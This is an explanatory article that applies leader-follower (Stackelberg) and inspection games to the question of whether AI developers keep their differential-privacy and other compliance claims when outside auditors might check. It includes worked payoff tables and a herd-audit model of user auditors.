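# Stackelberg Games of Developer Compliance Under the Threat of an External Audit

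## What is an audit threat, and what is a leader-follower game?

A Stackelberg game, or leader-follower game, is a mathematical model in which one party fixes its strategy and the other then responds. Researchers use these games to study whether an AI developer will keep a promise about its system when an outsider might check it.

Suppose a company trains a language model on its customers' messages and promises them a certain level of privacy protection. It adds random noise during training so that the finished model depends only slightly on any one customer's messages. The noise also makes the model less accurate, so the company can improve its product by adding less noise than it promised, and customers will notice only the improvement. Outsiders can find out, but this takes computing time and expertise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Auditing Differentially Private Algorithms with Epistemically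 Disparate Herd* (Yang, Zhang and Zhu, 2024) starts from this situation. In the paper's model, a public agreement sets the level of protection, and accuracy rises as protection weakens, so the developer is tempted to provide less protection than agreed.

The developer is the company that makes a claim about its system and chooses how far to honour it. The claim is the level of performance that the developer has promised or that a rule requires. A breach is performance that falls short of the claim, whether intentional or not. The auditor is an outside party that chooses whether to check and how thoroughly. The penalty is whatever the developer loses when an audit exposes a breach, which could be a fine, a contract or its users. The audit threat is the loss that a developer in breach should expect. It equals the probability of an audit, multiplied by the probability that the audit finds the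 breach, multiplied by the penalty.

### Differential privacy and its budget

The usual way to put a number on the promise is differential privacy. The idea is that someone who sees the result of a computation should hardly be able to tell whether any particular person's record went into it. Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy*, give the formal version. Take a randomised procedure M and two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

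Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S).

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a larger budget means weaker protection. At ε = 0, the two probabilities must be equal, so the output carries no information about any individual. At ε = 2, one probability may be about 7.4 times the other, and at ε = 8, nearly 3,000 times.

A survey with an embarrassing yes-or-no question illustrates the trade-off. Each respondent gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If the probability of a true answer rises to 9/10, the survey becomes more accurate, but the ratio increases to 9 and ε to about 2.2.

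In 2025, Google published a claim of this kind for a language model. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) states a budget, ε, of at most 2.0 and a second number, δ, of about one in ten billion, which is roughly the probability that the ε bound fails. On a test of trivia questions, the model scored 11.24, against 39.75 for Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size without this protection. The privacy protection does not explain the whole gap, since VaultGemma also used an older training recipe. The claim covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments). Repeated sequences count separately, and a document could enter the training mixture up to seven times. A person whose details recur therefore gets less protection than the stated budget suggests, and an auditor has to know this before calling anything a breach.

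How much would a developer gain by cheating? Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained four small models at several budgets. One of them, LLaMA-3.2-1B, sorted news stories by topic with these results:

| Privacy budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ε = 3 | 75.3% |
| ε = 5 | 76.0% |
| ε = 8 | 77.1% |
| No privacy protection | 90.1% |

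A developer that promised a budget of 3 and delivered 8 would gain less than two percentage points, while one that dropped the protection altogether would gain almost fifteen. In this experiment, the smaller breach would also be hard to detect and the larger one easy. At all three budgets, the researchers' attacks recovered none of the email addresses and phone numbers planted in the training data, and their test for whether a given record had been in the data did about as well as chance. Against the unprotected models, the attacks recovered at least 94% of the items planted fifty times. Noor and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might distinguish the budgets better.

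### What a check involves, and who carries it out

In the privacy auditing game that *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) sets out, the auditor tosses a coin to choose between two datasets that differ in one record, runs the developer's procedure on the chosen one, and guesses from the output which it was. A small ε limits how accurate the guesses can be, so the counts of right and wrong guesses give a lower bound on the true ε. If that bound exceeds the claimed value, the auditor has evidence of a breach. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) applies the same rule to δ. A bound below the claimed value proves very little, because a stronger attack might have produced a higher one.

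The method does catch breaches. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) describes an audit of an open-source program with a claimed ε of 0.21. The audit measured a lower bound of 2.79. The cause was a programming error, not a deliberate violation.

Auditing can also take a lot of computation. Before 2023, audits required hundreds or thousands of training runs, according to *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), which introduced a method that needs only one. That method gives a looser bound, so it is more likely to miss a breach. If the developer hasn't published its privacy budget, the auditor must first work out what it is. Apple announced in 2016 that it would use differential privacy but did not disclose its budget. To find it, Tang, Korolova and colleagues decompiled the software, traced its processes and altered its configuration files, as described in *Privacy Loss in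 Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017). They found a privacy loss of 1 or 2 for each item sent, but up to 16 a day across four applications, with the allowance renewed daily. This did not break any numerical promise, because Apple had not made one. In March 2025, the US standards agency NIST finalised guidelines to help organisations evaluate claims of differential privacy.

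Outsiders check more than privacy. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides AI audits into those of a company's governance, its security and the model itself. The auditors include the developer's own staff, firms that the developer selects or pays, and independent bodies such as government institutes, universities and civil-society groups. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside auditors to verify companies' claims about four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

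Brundage and colleagues report that in January 2026 most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. Developers who granted deeper access could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels of assurance and place the best current practice on the lowest. Only an audit at the top level could rule out serious deception by the developer, and nobody yet knows how to carry one out. The chance of detecting a breach could therefore be well below one when the developer is actively hiding it.

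### When a breach does not pay

Let a be the probability of an audit, d the probability that an audit finds a breach that exists, P the penalty and G the developer's gain from the breach. A breach does not pay when

a × d × P ≥ G.

Suppose a developer gains 4 by cheating and faces a penalty of 10 if caught. If audits never miss a breach (d = 1), the developer has no reason to cheat once the audit probability a reaches 0.4. If audits find only three breaches in ten (d = 0.3), the expected penalty is 0.3 × 10 = 3 even when an audit is certain, so the developer still comes out ahead by 1 and no audit rate is enough to deter cheating. With these stakes, auditing can deter cheating only if d is at least 0.4. Below that, the auditor needs a better test or a larger penalty (at least 13.3 if d = 0.3 and audits are certain).

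Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace this reasoning to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and credit Gary Becker with reviving it in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of his 1968 essay, assumes that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Since only the product of the three terms matters in the condition above, a high penalty can replace frequent checks. Becker concluded that the fine should be as large as possible, because fines cost little to impose compared with detecting offences. Offenders' wealth and aversion to risk limit how far this conclusion holds. How much AI companies stand to pay is a separate, empirical question.

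An audit can also wrongly accuse a developer that has kept its claim. Polinsky and Shavell point out that, like missed breaches, false accusations weaken deterrence, because they reduce the extra penalty a developer can expect from cheating. If f is the chance that an audit wrongly finds a breach, the condition becomes a × (d − f) × P ≥ G. With d = 0.8, the developer in the example complies at an audit rate of 0.5 if there are no false alarms, but a false-alarm rate of 0.1 raises the required audit rate to about 0.57.

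The conclusion that no audit rate is high enough assumes that the developer keeps its gain of 4 even after an audit exposes it. If the developer has to give back the gain on top of the penalty, exposure lowers its payoff by 14, and an audit rate of about 0.95 is enough to deter it even when d is only 0.3.

### From a condition to a game

So far we have treated the audit rate as fixed, but someone chooses it, and they have costs and aims too. When each side takes the other's choices into account, the situation is a game.

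A player's best response is the choice that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the auditor never checks, the developer's best response is to breach. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. The audit example has no equilibrium in fixed choices. If the auditor always checks, the developer complies, but checking a developer who always complies wastes money. If the auditor therefore stops checking, the developer breaches, and checking becomes worthwhile again. The equilibrium requires mixed strategies, in which each player chooses at random with set probabilities. With perfect detection, the auditor in this example checks four claims in ten, which leaves the developer indifferent between complying and breaching, and the developer breaches just often enough to make an audit worth its cost.

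That solution fits players who cannot see each other's choices. In a leader-follower game, the leader commits to a strategy first and the follower responds to it. A regulator that publishes its audit rate before the developer trains its model is a leader. In the model of Yang and colleagues, the developer leads, and its users follow by deciding whether the product lives up to the agreement. Game theorists solve these games by backward induction, reasoning from the last move to the first. In the regulator's game, the regulator works out that the developer will comply at any audit rate of 0.4 or higher, then picks 0.4 because it is the cheapest of those rates. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader's best strategy given how the follower will respond.

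The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described the original leader-follower game in 1934. In it, two firms sell the same product, and one sets its output before the other. Suppose the price is 120 minus the total output and production costs nothing. If the leader makes q units, the follower's best response is to make (120 − q)/2. The leader anticipates this and makes 60 units, the follower makes 30, and the price settles at 30. The leader earns 1,800 and the follower earns 900. If they had chosen at the same time, each would have made 40 units and earned 1,600.

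The leader's advantage depends on commitment, which means fixing its strategy in advance so that the follower can rely on it. Once the follower has settled on 30 units, the leader would do better to cut its own output to 45. If the follower expected that, it would produce more than 30. Commitment plays the same role in audits. In the survey chapter *Inspection games*, an inspector becomes the leader by announcing a strategy and binding itself to it. Like the leading firm, the regulator in the example is tempted to abandon its strategy, because once the developer has complied, the regulator has no reason to pay for the audit.

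The assumption that the follower sees the leader's move fits audits less well. In Stackelberg's model, the second firm sees the first firm's output. But a developer that leads has a strong incentive to hide a breach, so the auditor must infer the developer's choice from the system's behaviour and pay for the evidence.

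## Why does it matter who moves first?

In the running example, the developer gains 4 from a breach but loses 10 if an audit catches it, so a caught breach leaves the developer 6 worse off than compliance. The effect of moving first also depends on the auditor's payoffs. Suppose the auditor loses 8 from any breach and recovers 5 of that by catching it, and each audit uses up 1. Audits never miss a breach or wrongly accuse a developer. Game theorists call this a two-by-two inspection game because each of the two players has two choices.

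| | Developer complies | Developer breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor audits** | developer 0, auditor −1 | developer −6, auditor −4 |
| **Auditor does not audit** | developer 0, auditor 0 | developer 4, auditor −8 |

The payoff of −4 is a loss of 8, less the 5 recovered, plus the 1 spent on the audit. With the payoffs fixed, changing the timing moves the breach rate between zero and one in five, and the auditor's loss between zero and 1.6.

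### When neither side sees the other's choice

As before, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because one player would always want to switch. Certain compliance fails because an auditor that expected it would skip the audit to save its cost of 1, and the developer would then breach. If audits were free, the auditor would be indifferent between auditing a compliant developer and not, and compliance backed by an audit rate of 0.4 or more would be an equilibrium.

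With costly audits, both sides have to randomise. The audit rate a is again 0.4, where a breach gains the developer nothing on average (4 − 10a = 0). Let b be the breach rate. The auditor's expected payoff is −8b without an audit and −(1 − b) − 4b = −1 − 3b with one. The two are equal when 5b = 1, so b = 0.2. The developer's average payoff is 0 and the auditor's is −8 × 0.2 = −1.6. Few companies decide at random whether to keep their privacy promises, so it is more natural to read b as the share of developers, or of one developer's releases, that fall short.

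Each player has to randomise at a rate that keeps the other indifferent, so each rate depends only on the other player's payoffs. The audit rate of 0.4 is the developer's gain divided by its penalty (4/10), and the breach rate of 0.2 is the cost of an audit divided by what the auditor recovers by catching a breach (1/5).

A weaker test raises the breach rate as well as the audit rate. If audits find only eight in ten breaches, the breach rate rises to 0.25. If a test is so weak that no audit rate can deter a breach, changing the order of moves does not help.

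### When the auditor goes first

When the auditor moves first, it fixes an audit rate a that the developer can see and rely on. Below 0.4, the developer always breaches, and the auditor's payoff is −8 + 4a, which rises from −8 with no audits to nearly −6.4 as the rate approaches 0.4. Above 0.4, the developer always complies, and the auditor's only loss comes from auditing, so its payoff is −a. The auditor's best choice is therefore a rate just above 0.4, which prevents breaches and gives it a payoff of about −0.4.

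When the auditor commits first, it audits at practically the same rate as in the simultaneous game and the developer's payoff is still 0, but the developer no longer breaches. Von Stengel (2014) proves in *Recursive Inspection Games* that this holds for any two-by-two game with the same circular preferences, so long as the auditor prefers compliance to a breach at the audit rate that leaves the developer indifferent. Here the auditor's payoff at that rate is −0.4 if the developer complies and −6.4 if it breaches. In the simultaneous game the developer complies four times in five, so the auditor's expected payoff is 0.8 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × (−6.4) = −1.6. Commitment raises it to about −0.4 by eliminating the breaches.

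At a rate of exactly 0.4, the developer is indifferent between complying and breaching. If the developer breached at that rate, the auditor would have no best rate, since 0.401 would be better than 0.41 and 0.4001 better still. Game theorists usually assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, which they call optimistic tie-breaking. Von Stengel justifies this assumption by subgame perfection, the requirement that strategies remain best responses after every possible move. If a tie went against the auditor, it could always do better by raising its rate slightly, so the tie cannot go against the auditor in equilibrium.

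In practice, an auditor should set its audit rate well above the minimum needed to deter a breach, because it won't know the developer's gain exactly. Suppose it commits to a rate of 0.41 and the true gain is 4.5. Deterring a breach then takes a rate of 0.45, so the developer breaches every time and the auditor's payoff is about −6.4. A rate of 0.5 would have deterred the breach and added only 0.09 to the audit costs.

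### Two games in which the developer goes first

The developer nearly always acts first, training and releasing a system before any audit. But if the auditor can't see what the developer chose, its position is the same as if both had chosen at once, so the simultaneous solution still applies. The tax compliance game that Michael Graetz, Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde published in 1986 has much the same structure. The taxpayer files a return, and the tax agency then decides whether to audit it. The agency sees the reported income but not the true income, and has not committed to an audit rate. Filing first does not make the taxpayer a leader in Stackelberg's sense, because the agency can't tell whether the return is honest.

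For the developer to lead, the auditor has to learn something about the breach before deciding whether to audit. It could learn either of two things, with opposite results.

Suppose first that the auditor observes any breach directly before deciding whether to audit. We can then solve the game by backward induction. If the developer has breached, the auditor prefers an audit (−4) to none (−8), and the developer gets −6. If the developer has complied, the auditor doesn't audit, and the developer gets 0. The developer therefore complies, no audit takes place, and both sides get 0, which is the auditor's best result under any timing.

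Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, separate monitoring, which looks for violations, from investigation, which identifies the offender and gathers the evidence needed to punish it. In the visible game, the breach is already in plain view, so an audit can only be an investigation. That game fits an oil spill, or a chatbot that openly does what its maker said it would refuse to do, but it fits a privacy budget poorly, since the attacks that Noor and colleagues ran could not distinguish a budget of 3 from one of 8.

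Suppose instead that the auditor knows how often the developer breaches but cannot tell which releases are affected. At any known breach rate below 0.2, an audit costs more than it recovers on average, so the auditor doesn't audit. The developer can therefore commit to a rate just under 0.2, keep the gain from every breach, and earn about 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. The auditor gets about −1.6, as in the simultaneous game. If the developer breaches slightly more often than that, at a rate above 0.2, the auditor audits everything and the developer's payoff drops to about −1.2.

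| Timing | Audit rate | Breach rate | Developer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other's choice | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Auditor commits to an audit rate | just above 0.4 | 0 | 0 | about −0.4 |
| Developer moves and the auditor sees any breach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer commits to a known rate of hidden breaches | 0 | just under 0.2 | about 0.8 | about −1.6 |

"The developer leads" describes both of the last two rows, so its meaning in a paper depends on what the auditor observes. The third row requires that the auditor see each breach, at no cost, before it decides, and that the developer be unable to undo the breach. The fourth requires that the auditor know the developer's breach rate and be sure that the rate will hold. The herd audit model, in which users pay for imperfect evidence of what the developer did, falls somewhere between the two.

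The fourth row requires a developer that can bind itself not to breach every time, even though doing so without audits would earn it 4 instead of 0.8. The developer also can't very well announce that it will break its privacy promise in 19% of releases. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, assumed that the inspected party has already given its word and cannot openly threaten to break it. The survey chapter *Inspection games* dismissed leadership by the inspected party for the same reason. Leshem and Tabbach reply that an offender needs no announcement, since it can simply commit the offence. That works if the offence is visible and irreversible, so it supports the third row but not the fourth. And if the auditor stops auditing, as in the fourth row, it gets no fresh evidence about the breach rate it is relying on.

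The third row also has a weakness, because it treats the breach as all or nothing. Suppose the developer can fall short by a fraction s of the full breach, and everything except the cost of an audit scales to match. The developer then gains 4s, loses 10s if caught, and does 8s of harm, of which an audit recovers 5s. Even an auditor that sees s perfectly will act only if 5s is more than the audit's cost of 1. The developer therefore falls short by just under a fifth and gains about 0.8, and the auditor does nothing. These are the same payoffs as in the fourth row, although here nothing is hidden from the auditor. Leshem and Tabbach find the same pattern whenever the cost of enforcement rises in proportion to the chance of detection. They suggest that it may also explain the tacit understandings people believe exist between police and organised crime, where the police hold back as long as the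 criminals do.

Should an auditor try to lead, then, or wait and respond? In the table it would choose to wait, provided it could see any breach and breaches came in one size. Leshem and Tabbach study a smoother case. Their offender chooses a level of violation between 0 and 1, with each extra step worth less than the last, and their enforcer finds each extra point of detection more expensive than the one before. In one worked example, the results are as follows, with the enforcer's payoff rounded to one decimal:

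| Timing | Level of violation | Chance of detection | Enforcer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.73 | 0.40 | −0.6 |
| Enforcer leads | 0.44 | 0.58 | −0.5 |
| Offender leads and is seen | 0.49 | 0.30 | −0.4 |

The enforcer does best as a follower here because its savings on detection outweigh the slightly higher violation it tolerates. The ranking can reverse with other numbers. In a variant where the offender's gains are proportional to the violation and enforcement costs rise with the square of the detection rate, the enforcer should lead only if the sanction beyond confiscation of the gain exceeds a quarter of that gain. In the audit example it does, because the developer forfeits 4 and loses a further 6. If the penalty for a broken claim is trivial, committing to an audit rate achieves little, and an auditor that can see the breach may as well wait for it.

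### Does a larger penalty reduce breaches?

In the simultaneous game, a larger penalty doesn't reduce breaches, although the deterrence condition in the previous section suggests it should. If the penalty doubles to 20, the developer is indifferent when 4 − 20a = 0, so the audit rate falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The penalty isn't part of the auditor's calculation, so the breach rate stays at 0.2. The auditor still gets −1.6 and the developer still gets 0. With half as many audits, the share of cases that end in a caught breach falls from 8% to 4%.

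The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument famous. *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) contrasts someone deciding whether to go out without an umbrella with a driver deciding whether to speed when police may be patrolling. Only the driver faces an opponent who reacts to what people do. Tsebelis calls treating the police like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, because Crusoe was alone on his island and had no opponent. A later article states the conclusion in its title, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990). On this view, the way to cut breaches is to change the auditor's incentives. For example, halving the cost of an audit to 0.5 would halve the breach rate to 0.1.

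The result provoked a long argument, and several of the objections are easy to check in the example.

Tsebelis's result holds only if both sides are already randomising. With a penalty of 3, the developer gains from a breach even if an audit is certain, so it always breaches. Raising the penalty from 3 to 10 cuts the breach rate from 1 to 0.2, but raising it beyond 10 doesn't reduce the rate any further.

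It also requires that the auditor get nothing from the penalty. If the auditor keeps the 10, catching a breach is worth 15 to it, and the breach rate falls to 1/15, or about 0.07. Doubling the penalty then lowers the rate to 1/25, or 0.04. A regulator funded by fines is in roughly this position, while a university lab that publishes its findings is not.

The result also fails if breaches come in degrees. Leshem and Tabbach show that in their model a higher sanction lowers both the violation and the detection rate, even under simultaneous moves, which they say contradicts Tsebelis. In their worked example, doubling the sanction lowers the level of violation from 0.73 to about 0.58 and the chance of detection from 0.40 to about 0.34. The offender reduces its violation because each increase in the violation now carries a larger expected sanction. It can't make this adjustment in the two-by-two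 game, where it can only comply or violate.

The effect of a larger penalty also depends on who moves first. If the auditor commits first, doubling the penalty halves the audit rate it needs and so halves its costs, from about 0.4 to 0.2, with no breaches at either penalty level. Becker's advice to use large penalties in place of frequent checks works in this case.

Weissing and Ostrom (1991) concluded in *Crime and Punishment* that Tsebelis's claim holds in some games of this kind and fails in others. In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) answered his critics by getting his original result in two richer models, one in which each side is unsure about the other and one with more than two strategies. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (Chiarini and Marzano, 2016) applies his game to tax evasion.

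The strong claim, that penalties have no effect, looks too fragile to base policy on, since it fails under several ordinary changes to the game. A weaker claim holds up better. When auditors can choose how much they check, a drop in audits is likely to offset part of any increase in the penalty. This also happens in Leshem and Tabbach's simultaneous game, where the chance of detection falls as the sanction rises. A lawmaker who raises the fine for a false privacy claim and assumes that the audit rate will stay the same is making the mistake Tsebelis described.

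### Where inspector leadership came from

The idea that an inspector should announce its strategy came out of arms control. In 1962, Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed a game in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover. The inspected party can count the inspections and choose when to violate. Dresher treated the game as zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. In a zero-sum game, committing first to a randomised strategy brings no advantage, because the Nash and Stackelberg solutions coincide.

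Maschler dropped that assumption four years later. He reasoned that a caught violation leaves both sides worse off than legal behaviour, since for the inspector it means the inspection regime has failed. Because both sides want to avoid that outcome, the inspector can benefit from commitment. Maschler let the inspector announce its inspection probabilities and found that it could use essentially the same ones as before, while the other side stopped violating for as long as any inspections remained.

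In a small case worked out with von Stengel's formulas, commitment halves the inspector's expected loss. There are two periods and one inspection. An undetected violation gives the inspectee a payoff of 1 and the inspector −1, while a caught violation gives the inspectee −1 and the inspector −0.5. Without commitment, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/3, the inspectee violates in that period with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected loss is 2/3. With commitment, the inspector still inspects in the first period with probability 1/3, but the inspectee complies in that period. It violates in the second only if the inspection has already been used, which happens with probability 1/3, so the inspector's expected loss is 1/3.

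By 1992, inspector leadership was familiar enough to be a starting assumption. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) assume that the inspector tells the other side its procedures, and observe that under reasonable conditions the other side then acts legally. They could therefore concentrate on choosing good procedures when inspections can raise false alarms. The chapter *Inspection games*, by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, collects this work along with applications to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

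### What makes the auditor's commitment credible?

The auditor keeps the advantage of moving first only while the developer believes the announcement. If the developer expects the auditor to give in to the temptation to skip its audits, the game becomes simultaneous again.

Von Stengel describes a physical remedy, a "roulette wheel" or similar device that decides with a verifiable probability whether an inspection takes place. Verification matters because random audits are hard to police from outside. At an audit rate of 0.4, six developers in ten see no auditor even when the auditor is honest. Unless everyone can watch the draw, a developer who is not audited cannot tell whether the auditor skipped a required audit or the draw did not call for one.

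Another remedy is to pay for audits early, because an auditor saves nothing by cancelling audits it has already paid for. Leshem and Tabbach give the examples of employment contracts that are costly to break and detection equipment that has no other use. They also consider a promise to investigate if and only if a violation occurs. If offenders believed it, they would comply and the enforcer would never have to spend anything. Leshem and Tabbach set this promise aside because it would be costly to establish and is unlikely to be credible.

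Reputation can also give the auditor some reason to keep to its announcement. Suppose the draw calls for an audit and the auditor skips it, saving 1. If developers notice and stop trusting the announcement, the auditor gets −1.6 in each later round instead of −0.4. Even an auditor that gives each round only half the weight of the one before would lose 1.2 in total by cheating, more than the 1 it saved. But an auditor whose budget or mandate runs out next year has less to lose. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) studies a setting of this type, in which one lasting inspector faces a changing population of would-be offenders who are not fully rational.

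Computer scientists have also modeled the auditor as the leader. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records. Employees learn the hospital's audit strategy either because it publishes its algorithm or because they watch what it does. The paper also draws on a principle from security engineering, that a system must be safe even if attackers know how it works. An audit scheme that deters only while it is secret would fail that requirement.

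A hospital controls its own audit policy and will still be operating next year. Outside auditors of AI developers often have neither advantage, because developers can influence the timing and scope of audits, as Brundage and colleagues describe. An auditor that needs the developer's permission to start cannot commit to an audit rate, even if it announces one.

### Regulators and AI firms as leaders

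*A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) applies the leader-follower idea to AI regulation as a whole. A firm chooses a strategy for investment, research and deployment, and that strategy determines how its systems score on performance, robustness, explainability, fairness, privacy and security. A regulator chooses rules and standards. The firm wants the highest return after the costs the rules impose, and the regulator wants the smallest loss from the technology's risks. Either can move first. The framework assumes optimistic tie-breaking, which means that a follower with several equally good responses picks the one that is best for the leader.

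Zhang and colleagues would let firms lead in civil uses such as shopping recommendations, where mistakes do little harm and the regulator can't predict how the technology will develop. They would have the regulator lead in military and safety-critical fields, such as medicine and self-driving cars, because a wrong decision there may be irreversible and firms don't bear all the harm it causes. They also propose a second test, under which the regulator leads whenever a system's capability passes some threshold. The two tests can conflict. If a very capable general-purpose model is used to recommend shoes, the firm would lead under the first test and the regulator under the second. Zhang and colleagues note that the tests produce four combinations, but they don't settle which test prevails.

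In Zhang and colleagues' framework, who leads is a policy choice, made by weighing innovation against risk. In an inspection game, by contrast, it depends largely on what the follower can observe and what the leader can commit to. A government can declare that firms lead in some sector, but doing so won't help it observe a breach.

In Zhang and colleagues' equations, the regulator's loss also depends directly on how the firm's systems actually perform. Their framework includes no audit, no chance of detection and no claims that might be false. When firms lead, the regulator responds to what they actually did, as in the visible version of the audit game. If the regulator could see only what firms said about their systems, the outcome would be the same as in the simultaneous game, with its breach rate of one in five. Zhang and colleagues leave computing the equilibria to future work, so their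 framework gives reasons for choosing a leader but predicts no compliance rate to compare with the four in the table.

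## What happens when the developer moves first and its users do the auditing?

Unlike Zhang and colleagues' framework, the herd audit model of Yang and colleagues includes an audit, a claim that may be false, and auditors who can misjudge it. The developer first chooses a privacy budget, then a user looks at what the product does and decides whether the developer has honored its claim. Yang and colleagues presented the model in 2023 at GameSec, a conference on game theory and security, and extended it in *Herd Accountability of Privacy-Preserving Algorithms* (2025).

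Outsiders who audit an algorithm often scrape its outputs in bulk or run sock puppets, which are fake accounts that record what the service shows them. Yang and colleagues regard these methods as slow and expensive, since many need custom software. Users already see the product's output, and the developer has a reason to care about their verdict because it can change the public's view of the product. The scheme's weakness is that users differ widely in expertise and access to information. Yang and colleagues call this epistemic disparity, and much of the model is about its effects.

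### The developer's choice

A public agreement fixes the promised budget, ε′. The developer is one of two types, and the auditor doesn't know which. A responsible developer never exceeds ε′. Because accuracy rises with the budget, it uses exactly ε′ and no less. An irresponsible developer uses a larger budget, and its payoff is

accuracy(ε) + β × Pr(the developer passes the audit).

The number β is how much the developer values passing the audit, in units of accuracy. With β = 1, the developer would trade ten percentage points of accuracy for a ten-point higher chance of passing.

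A user always delivers a verdict, so this game has no separate audit rate. As before, let d be the chance that the auditor catches a breach and f the chance that she wrongly fails a compliant developer. A breach does not benefit the developer when β × (d − f) is at least as large as the accuracy gained from it. This is the earlier deterrence condition with an audit probability of 1 and β as the penalty, but d and f now depend on how much the auditor chooses to find out.

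### How much will an auditor pay to find out?

Yang and colleagues base their auditor on the economist Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention. In this theory, people could learn almost anything relevant to a decision, but learning takes effort, so they stop when more information is no longer worth it.

The auditor starts with a prior, the probability she gives to each type of developer before she has any evidence. She gathers evidence, updates the prior to a posterior by Bayes' rule, and reports either compliance or a breach. Her objective is the expected payoff from the verdict minus λ × I. Here I is the mutual information between the evidence and the truth, or the average amount by which the evidence reduces her uncertainty. The multiplier λ, which Yang and colleagues call the epistemic factor, is the amount each unit of information subtracts from her payoff, and it is lower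 for an expert than for a novice. Settling a fifty-fifty question completely takes ln 2 ≈ 0.69 units of information, which would reduce her payoff by 0.07 at λ = 0.1 and by 6.9 at λ = 10.

After seeing the evidence, the auditor should report a breach if its probability exceeds a threshold set by her losses from the two possible errors. If she loses 1 by failing a compliant developer and 4 by passing one in breach, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the two losses are equal, it is 50%.

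With equal priors and a loss of 1 for either error, the optimal amount of evidence gives the user a 1/(1 + e^(−1/λ)) chance of reaching the right verdict.

| Information cost λ | Chance of a correct verdict | Spent on information | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 52% | 0.01 | 0.49 |

Guessing would give her an average loss of 0.5. At λ = 10, she does hardly better because she acquires almost no information. She spends more on information at λ = 1 than at either extreme.

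In this first version, the auditor designs her own test. Once the developer enters the game, her evidence is instead the product's output, and the developer's budget determines how likely each output is. She can decide only how strongly the output should affect her verdict, and λ becomes the penalty for moving the verdict away from her prior.

For a given output s, passing the developer has an expected loss equal to the probability of a breach, and failing it has an expected loss equal to the probability of compliance. Let r be the chance that she passes it. With equal priors and equal losses, she chooses r to minimise

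r × P(breach | s) + (1 − r) × P(compliance | s) + λ × (the distance of r from one half),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r = 1 / (1 + exp([P(breach | s) − P(compliance | s)] / λ)).

If λ is very large, the exponent is close to zero and she passes the developer half the time, whatever she has seen. If λ is very small, she nearly always gives the verdict that the evidence favours, however slightly.

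Yang and colleagues call r the auditor's confidence in compliance and also use it as the developer's chance of passing. The second reading works better. If the evidence implies a 36% chance of compliance, a well-informed auditor's confidence should be 36%, yet at λ = 0.1 the formula gives r = 0.05. That value makes sense as how often she passes such developers, but not as her belief that they comply.

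### An example with three budgets

Yang and colleagues analyse a case with three possible budgets but leave it in symbols. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Budget | Accuracy gained | Chance that the output is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed | 0 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| High | 0.3 | 0.9 |

We can picture the output as the result of a membership test. The auditor guesses whether a particular record was in the training data, and an output of 1 means she guessed right. At the claimed budget, she does no better than a coin toss. Suppose β = 1, the two types are equally likely, and each audit error carries a loss of 1.

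If an auditor has an information cost of 0.1 and correctly anticipates that an irresponsible developer will use the high budget, it expects an output of 1 with probability 0.9 from an irresponsible developer and 0.5 from a responsible one. After an output of 1, the probability of compliance is therefore 0.5/1.4 = 0.357, and that of a breach is 0.643. Dividing the difference, 0.286, by the information cost gives 2.86, and the formula then gives a 5.4% chance of passing. After an output of 0, the probability of compliance is 0.833, and the developer passes 99.9% of the time. Overall, the high-budget developer passes with probability 0.9 × 0.054 + 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.149. Adding 0.3 for accuracy brings its payoff to 0.449.

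The same steps for the middle budget give a 15.9% chance of passing after a 1 and a 92.4% chance after a 0. The overall chance of passing is 38.8%, and the payoff is 0.488. If the irresponsible developer complies, both types produce the same outputs, so the evidence can't distinguish them. The auditor then relies only on her prior and passes half of all developers, which makes the payoff 0.500.

| Information cost | Claimed budget | Middle budget | High budget |
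|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.488 | 0.449 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.599 | 0.795 |

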